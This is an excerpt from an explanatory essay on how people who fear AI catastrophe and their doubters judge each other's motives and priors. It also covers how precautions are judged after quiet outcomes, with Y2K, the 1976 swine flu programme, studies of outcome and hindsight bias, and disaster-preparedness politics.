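Alexander also points out that the leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, which is a strong reply to anyone who thinks they invented the danger to help their businesses.

It is a weaker reply to Stoller. A company's leaders can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that suit the company, and they may believe those rules are the safest. People can therefore accept a warning as sincere and still examine who would gain from the remedy. Amodei's call is also a fairly weak signal in this respect, because a slowdown that applied to every company would set Anthropic back much less than stopping alone, which it no longer promises to do.

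Doubters also charge that the warnings express a worldview. In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, the journalist Sigal Samuel describes reading Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think a superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and then people who think AI is a normal technology. Each side seemed convincing in turn, like a drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit but never both at once. Samuel concluded that each side had a worldview, in which assumptions, values, and ways of interpreting evidence and making predictions all support one another.

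This fairly describes how people with different priors can read the same evidence differently. It is a weak objection to either side in particular, since by Samuel's account the people who expect normal progress have a worldview too. Yudkowsky has put the odds of catastrophe at 99.5%. In the worked example, Restrict is the best policy for anyone who puts them above 82.9%, so a critic who disliked the policy would have to challenge his estimate and the assumptions behind it.

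### Planners suspect doubters too

The same reasoning about hidden motives applies equally when planners judge doubters. Some people have an interest in denying a danger, and a planner who thinks almost nobody could sincerely be calm about it will suspect most of the people who are. Zhou (2026), in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, is equally cynical about both sides, treating the AI companies' calls to slow down and the hardware makers' public rebuttals as moves in a contest over who writes the rules. If both sides have something to gain, pointing out their motives can't show which is right about the danger.

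*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes similar accusations between researchers who focus on present harms from AI and those who focus on losing control of it. In the stereotype, which the paper rejects as too simple, the first group says wealthy people worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to reach them. The second group complains that critics insult them instead of arguing, for example by comparing their views to religion, and that they are punished professionally for raising concerns in good faith.

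Bristow and colleagues think the conflict stems partly from disagreement about how likely an uncontrollable AI is. They say this disagreement also contributes to disputes over whether people who express concern are acting in good faith, as one would expect from the table.

### What podcast guests disagree about

If hidden motives or opposed values drove the dispute over AI, we might expect the two sides' stated arguments to differ over what is worth protecting. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the points where the arguments do differ, using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which has featured many prominent AI researchers and executives. The figures here come from a September 2026 revision, which covers 493 episodes.

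The researchers had language models break each guest's reasoning into premises and label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a claim about cause and effect, or a value judgement. The models then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that 82% reached incompatible conclusions. Within those pairs, they looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

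| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements about existential risk | Share of all premises in those arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Guests therefore disagreed about values less often than their arguments would suggest. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks a world with many good AI systems could recover from failures. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves, and expects no second chance after a failure. More generally, optimists thought people can control AI because they design it, while pessimists thought its abilities emerge in ways its makers can't foresee.

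An earlier abstract of *Why They Disagree* reported no significant disagreement on moral values, which is slightly too strong given the 11%. People also often leave their values unstated. The models tried to fill in these premises, and two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, but a model could still miss a value that a speaker took for granted. The eight-week study of AI forecasters offers some independent support, because its participants had plenty of time to raise any conflict over values and still differed mainly about what would happen.

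Koçak and colleagues studied what people said and made no claim about their motives. A guest with a hidden motive would presumably also talk about causes and forecasts, so the study can't rule out such motives. It does show that the two sides have an ordinary disagreement about how the technology works, which could explain their conclusions without bad faith.

### Judging a plan by someone else's prior

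To judge a planner fairly, a doubter has to ask separately whether the plan is a good idea by the doubter's own estimate and whether it is reasonable for someone with the planner's estimate. Prepare is not a good idea by the doubter's estimate, but it is reasonable given the planner's, so the doubter can vote against it and still respect the person who proposed it.

The same test can count against a planner, such as the one who puts the probability at 20% and demands Restrict. A doubter can point out that error without disputing the probability.

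But this test would excuse almost anything if people could choose whatever prior they liked. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the philosopher W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them and sends it to sea full of emigrants. The shipowner sincerely believes the ship is safe, but Clifford thought him guilty because he came to believe this by stifling his doubts when he should have investigated them.

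A planner's prior is open to blame for similar reasons. Simply being far from other people's estimates isn't one of them, but these are:

- *The planner ignores evidence.* A planner who accepts a finding that counts strongly against the threat, and still says 20%, has stopped reasoning from evidence.
- *The planner's number changes with its use.* A person might say 20% when asking for a budget and 1% when deciding whether to buy a house in the danger zone.
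- *The planner doesn't answer critics.* The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that ordinary people can judge whether experts are trustworthy without judging the science itself. One bad sign is an expert who keeps repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it and never replies to them.

The more a plan would burden other people, the more the planner owes it to them to check the estimate behind it. A household that stores food because of a careless guess harms hardly anyone else, but an official who wants to halt an industry should be able to show how they reached their estimate and what would change it.

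Doubters have to meet the same standard, since Clifford's shipowner was himself a doubter. Each group in the eight-week study could fairly call the other mistaken, but both had read and debated so much that it would be hard to call either negligent.

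## How planners are judged once the outcome is known

If people worried about a catastrophe persuade the government to prepare, and the period of danger passes without one, the doubters will say this proves they were right, and the worried will say the preparations worked. Both explanations fit the outcome, so the two sides could disagree for years without anyone being careless or dishonest.

### What a quiet outcome shows

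In the worked example, the chance of escaping the catastrophe after Prepare is 60% if the threat is real and 100% if it isn't. Escape is therefore 0.6 times as likely if the threat was real as if it wasn't, so after seeing it, both groups should multiply their odds that the threat was real by 0.6.

| Policy | Chance of a quiet outcome if the threat is real | The worried group's estimate afterwards (from 20%) | The doubters' estimate afterwards (from 0.12%) |
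|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prepare | 60% | 13% | 0.07% |
| Restrict | 95% | 19% | 0.11% |

Only waiting would settle whether the threat is real, and the worried group thought waiting was too dangerous. After planners choose Restrict, the two groups disagree almost exactly as much as before. The more effective a precaution is, the less anyone can learn from its success about whether it was needed. A perfect precaution would leave every estimate of the threat unchanged, since nothing would happen whether or not the threat was real.

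The preparedness paradox is that when preparation works, people see no harm and conclude that there was nothing to prepare for. They can just as easily make the opposite mistake and credit a useless precaution with preventing a disaster that was never coming.

Even worried planners should expect most precautions to look wasted. If they choose Prepare and no catastrophe follows, they should think there is a 13% chance that it saved the country and an 87% chance that it made no difference. Prepare was still a good decision, because it cost 10 and they expected it to save 120. For a planner whose initial probability of catastrophe was just above the 1.67% threshold, the chance that it made any difference is only about 1%.

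### The Y2K bug

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits to save memory, so 2000 and 1900 were both stored as 00. In the late 1990s engineers feared that payrolls, banks, power stations and telephone networks would fail on 1 January 2000. The United States spent about $100 billion on checks and repairs. Estimates of worldwide spending range from $200 billion to more than $500 billion. When the date came, people reported hundreds of faults, but no serious disruption.

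The economist John Quiggin (2005) thinks most of this money was wasted. In *The Y2K scare*, he points to countries that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only its critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Italy came through unharmed, and small businesses and schools that had done nothing also reopened in January with few problems.

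An article in The Conversation replies that software patches went out worldwide, so the countries that prepared also protected those that didn't, such as South Korea and Russia. John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's effort, gave a similar explanation in the US Department of State's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). Engineers spent about a year testing lifts before finding that they were safe, and countries that started late could read the results and skip that work. He added that many developing countries still ran their power and telephone systems on analogue equipment, which did not depend on the date.

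Quiggin had heard versions of this reply and was not persuaded. Italy had many computers, and the official account held that somebody had to check vast numbers of individual devices, which a country could hardly do by borrowing research. If borrowing did work, Australia could have borrowed too, instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion.

The reply explains why Italy's lack of trouble doesn't show that the bug was harmless. It doesn't show that Australia spent its money well, because somebody had to write the patches and test the lifts, but not every country had to.

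Tests run before 2000 are better evidence of the Y2K risk than the calm that followed. Nextgov (1999) quotes an executive at Bell Atlantic, a telephone company that spent close to $400 million on Y2K preparations, as saying that its tests found "some serious issues that needed to be corrected". EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"* describes a US missile warning system that malfunctioned when testers set its clocks forward to 2000. Companies and officials had a reason to justify their spending, but a fault found in a test is real regardless of what happened in January 2000.

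In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected the Y2K bug to cause 2–3% of the chips built into machinery to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had cut the estimate to 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The committee admitted that the small number of failures abroad was "somewhat surprising" but judged the American spending justified, because the evidence from 1998 and early 1999 had made the threat look real.

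That is a reasonable defence of starting the work, but a much weaker one of continuing on the same scale as the evidence changed. Quiggin notes that many organisations, some of them badly prepared, entered their 2000 financial year during 1999, and that no critical system failed. One consultancy had predicted that 35% of all Y2K failures would happen in 1999. The repairs to banking and other critical systems were probably worthwhile, but much of the checking of ordinary devices probably wasn't. Nobody can say how much of the money was well spent, partly because governments hardly tried to find out. Australia's official account ran to 17 pages and didn't compare costs with benefits.

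### The epidemic that never came

In early 1976 a new swine flu virus infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. It resembled the virus that scientists then associated with the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole US population, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine between October and December. The virus never spread beyond the base. Doctors found that the vaccine had caused some cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can lead to paralysis, with roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The government stopped the programme in December.

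The preparations can't explain this quiet outcome, because the virus had disappeared months before the first injection and countries that vaccinated nobody had no epidemic either. People still argue about how large the Y2K threat was, but they know that the swine flu epidemic was not coming. The remaining question about swine flu is whether officials acted sensibly on what they knew at the time.

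In March, officials knew that a new virus could pass between people and that vaccine takes months to make, so ordering it then was easy to defend. By October, they also knew that the virus had not reappeared anywhere, even during the southern hemisphere's winter. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, had by then argued for storing the new vaccine until there was another outbreak. His plan would have kept most of the protection without exposing healthy people to side effects. Critics can therefore fault the decision to go ahead with vaccination in October without relying on hindsight.

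### Judging a decision by its result

People often judge a decision by a result the decision-maker could not have known, a habit called outcome bias. To measure it, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose bypass surgery for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

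The students had all the information the physician had, so they learned nothing new about the quality of the choice from the death. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but still showed the bias.

Another experiment used gambles, where nobody could suspect that the decision-maker had hidden information. Forty students rated a man's choice between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300, this time on a scale from −30 to 30. When he took the gamble, they rated his choice 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the certain $200, students who learned that the gamble would have lost rated his choice 15.1, and those who learned that it would have won rated it 9.3.

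When people are told what would have happened under the other choice, they also take that into account. For most precautions nobody can tell them, so the public sees what Prepare cost but not the catastrophe it may have prevented.

Results are sometimes relevant, though. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is reasonable evidence of a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. It can also be evidence about the forecasts behind a decision. Under any of the three policies in the worked example, a catastrophe is about 167 times as likely on the worried group's estimate as on the doubters'. If one happened, people would have good reason to distrust the doubters' next forecast, even if waiting was the right choice for anyone who put the risk at 0.12%. If no catastrophe happened after Prepare, that would favour the doubters by a factor of only 1.09, because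 the worried group had given that outcome a probability of 92%.

### Remembering the past as more predictable than it was

Baron and Hershey fixed the probabilities in advance. In real disputes people have to reconstruct them, so hindsight bias also affects their judgment. Once people know that something happened, they overestimate how likely it looked beforehand.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, showed how much knowing the outcome can matter when people judge flood precautions. They divided 76 Stanford students into three groups and played each group a half-hour recording with slides. One group heard a city committee discuss whether to employ a winter operator for a new drawbridge, who could raise it if ice or debris blocked the river. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the students were to recommend hiring one only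 if they thought the annual chance of a flood was above 10%.

The other two groups heard the same evidence, presented as a trial. The city had not hired an operator, a loose barge and ice had dammed the river in the bridge's first winter, and a flooded bakery was suing. These students had to hold the city liable if, given what it knew when it decided, the chance of a flood had been above 10%.

Before the flood, 24% of students wanted the operator. Afterwards, 57% held the city liable for not having one. The judge also warned one of the trial groups about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have gone differently. These instructions made almost no difference. In that group, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who heard no warning.

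The students decided alone, and a trial may make people more inclined to assign blame than a committee meeting does. Kamin and Rachlinski also admit that the error could be in the judgments made beforehand, if people underestimate dangers that have not yet struck. Either way, a city that did what three quarters of people thought sensible would have lost in court more often than not.

People also misremember their own opinions. For *Hindsight Bias and Trust in Government* (2022), Herz, Kistler and colleagues asked Americans on 15 March 2020 which COVID-19 restrictions they wanted. In mid-April, near the peak of the first wave, the researchers asked the same people to recall their answers, paying them 25 cents for each correct recollection. On average, people remembered wanting stricter rules than they had chosen.

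Someone who believes they wanted a lockdown all along will think the government should have known better. To test this, the researchers had half the participants say what the government should have done in March before recalling their own earlier answers. This made their memories less accurate, and their trust in government fell 0.14 standard deviations more than the other half's. The effect is small, and the order of the questions might have lowered trust in some other way, but the study concerns a real government in a real emergency.

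### Avoiding blame

Officials who expect to be judged like this have a reason to prevent the events the public would blame them for, which may not be the events with the greatest expected harm. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, studied this problem in terrorism policy. In a pilot study, most students said the government should weigh both the likelihood and the consequences of an attack, and almost none said it should try to avoid blame.

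Their other answers did not follow this principle. In one experiment, 111 Princeton students rated from 0 to 6 how much they would blame the government for failing to stop various attacks. Attacks with a hijacked airliner averaged 3.5 and truck bombs 2.9, although the students thought truck bombs were more likely and the descriptions gave the same death toll for both.

Professionals did much the same. The researchers surveyed about 300 members of a society for decision analysts, who are trained to multiply losses by probabilities. Each member rated 14 attacks on either blame or likelihood, and then rated how high a priority each attack should have in the budget. On average, budget priority correlated at 0.63 with blame and only 0.23 with likelihood.

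In a further experiment with 180 adults, telling people how the attacks ranked by likelihood shifted their budget priorities towards the likelier ones but had no effect on whom they would blame. The groups were small, with about 18 people each, and all the attacks were imaginary. If the result holds, officials can win support for a sensible budget by explaining the probabilities, but the explanation will not protect them from blame after an attack.

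Quiggin thinks a similar fear drove the spending on Y2K. A manager who proposed to fix systems only when they failed would gain little if proved right and would be blamed, and perhaps sued, after a serious failure, while one who overspent risked almost nothing. This could help explain why the English-speaking countries, where people rely more on suing for damages, spent the most. Koskinen defended the spending but described much the same incentive, saying that no executive could have excused a major failure by pointing to the money saved.

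Leaders can attract blame even when no catastrophe occurs. *When are leaders blamed for bad events that never happened?* (Roese, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 1,927 Americans judged how much blame Presidents Trump and Biden deserved for disasters that did not occur, such as a nuclear attack. The researchers described each disaster either as having nearly happened or as having remained a distant possibility. People assigned more blame when told that the disaster had nearly happened, and the difference was larger for the president they opposed.

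According to Kellogg Insight's *When Disaster Almost Strikes, Who Takes the Heat?* (2026), the study also asked about praise for disasters that had not happened. People praised the president they supported no more than the one they opposed. A leader who gets through a dangerous period may therefore face extra blame from opponents but get no extra credit from supporters.

### Do voters reward preparation?

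Fear of blame may not always lead governments to prepare too much. The United States, for example, seems to have built too few flood defences. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after natural disasters and $195 million a year on preparing for them.

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared spending on disaster relief and preparedness with presidential votes in more than 3,000 counties from 1988 to 2004. Counties that received more relief gave more votes to the president's party. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.8 percentage points to the party's vote share, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes.

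Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on preparedness over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the extra spending prevented $49.4 million of damage and cost $6.7 million. Each dollar saved about $7 in that cycle, and about $15 once later cycles were included, after deductions for interest and for defences wearing out.

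The $15 is an average over the projects that governments chose to fund, and the next project might save less. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.105% would also put the saving anywhere from about $3 to $27. Even a $3 saving would make preparedness a bargain, so the conclusion that the government spent too little is more certain than the $15 estimate.

The county votes may also help explain why floods and Y2K turned out differently. Disaster damage by itself had no clear effect on the vote for the president's party. A president who neglected flood defences apparently lost little when a flood came, and could win votes by sending relief. Y2K, by contrast, had a fixed date, and it was clear who would be to blame if a company's computers failed. Healy and Malhotra mention airport security after the September 2001 attacks as another exception, because travellers can see it.

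In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the conclusion that "voters seem interested only in the cure", arguing that votes do not directly reveal what people want. They surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% said that government should put preventing disasters ahead of relief, and 20% said the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

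The survey also described governors running for re-election who had or had not raised spending on prevention or relief, with any increase funded by higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Raising spending on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much support as raising it on relief, whereas in the election results prevention spending won no votes.

Both findings can be right. The researchers told people taking the survey exactly what each governor had done. Voters in a real county may never hear that an agency has strengthened a levee, but they notice a relief payment. Healy and Malhotra found that only relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while money for clearing debris or repairing public property did not. Gilens and colleagues add that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. Politicians who believe this have little reason to advertise their work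 on prevention, so voters still don't hear about it.

Healy and Malhotra looked for signs that voters reward the largest projects, which are presumably the most visible, and found none. But size is a poor measure of visibility, and they had no data on news coverage.

Ballot measures are a better test, because voters can see what they are paying for. Gilens and colleagues found 11 referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put to voters between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all referendums put forward by state legislatures. The difference means little with only 11 cases, but voters plainly do not reject prevention when asked about it. In 2006, California voters approved one of these measures, a $4.1 billion flood-control bond, with 64% of the vote. Healy and Malhotra credit the result to Hurricane Katrina, which had flooded New Orleans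 the year before. Voters may support prevention most readily just after the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent.

In a referendum, people also judge a plan in advance, when they can compare its cost with the danger. By the next election the money has been spent, and the disaster has either happened or people have forgotten the danger. In the late 1990s the federal government ran Project Impact, a small programme that helped communities prepare for disasters. The Bush administration cancelled it in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, where people credited the programme with limiting the damage.

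### Fairer tests of a past plan

Planners and their critics can make later judgements fairer by writing down their forecasts in advance. They should record the chance of catastrophe under each policy, their reasons, and what evidence would change their minds. Memory is no substitute for this record, because people misremember even their own opinions after a month. Quiggin published his doubts about Y2K in September 1999, so readers can check that he had them before the outcome was known. A written record might also reduce hindsight bias in court, which the judge's warning in the flood experiment failed to do, although that experiment didn't test written records.

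Comparison with places that did not prepare can reveal much more about a threat than the planner's own uneventful outcome. In the worked example, if a neighbouring country faced the same threat, waited and came to no harm, both groups would know that the threat was not real. This holds only if the neighbour had no protection. If other countries' preparations gave it a separate 60% chance of escaping a real threat, the worried should lower their estimate from 20% only to about 8%. Much of the argument over Italy and Y2K is about how much Italy benefited from other countries' preparations.

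Near misses provide evidence without requiring a disaster. The students in the drawbridge experiment were told that the river had reached dangerous levels 14 times in 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. Such records help show how often a precaution is likely to matter. A failed test of a computer with its clock set forward is useful for the same reason. But people are too ready to see near misses under leaders they oppose, so planners should define in advance what will count as one. They should also ask what stopped the near miss from becoming a disaster. A precaution that did so was worthwhile, but if it was luck, the defences may need more work.

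An agency that makes many similar decisions can be judged on all of them together. Suppose it prepares against fifty unrelated threats like the one in the worked example, and gives each a 20% chance of being real. Its precautions cost 500 in total, so they would pay for themselves by preventing a single catastrophe. The agency should still expect about four catastrophes despite these precautions. If there are none, it has probably been overestimating the danger, because by its own estimates the chance of no catastrophes is only about 1.5%.

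This works for river floods, disease outbreaks and software faults, which happen often enough to count, but it works badly for rarer dangers. If the agency gave each threat a 2% chance, still enough to justify preparing, it would take about 520 threats that didn't happen to cast as much doubt on its estimates.
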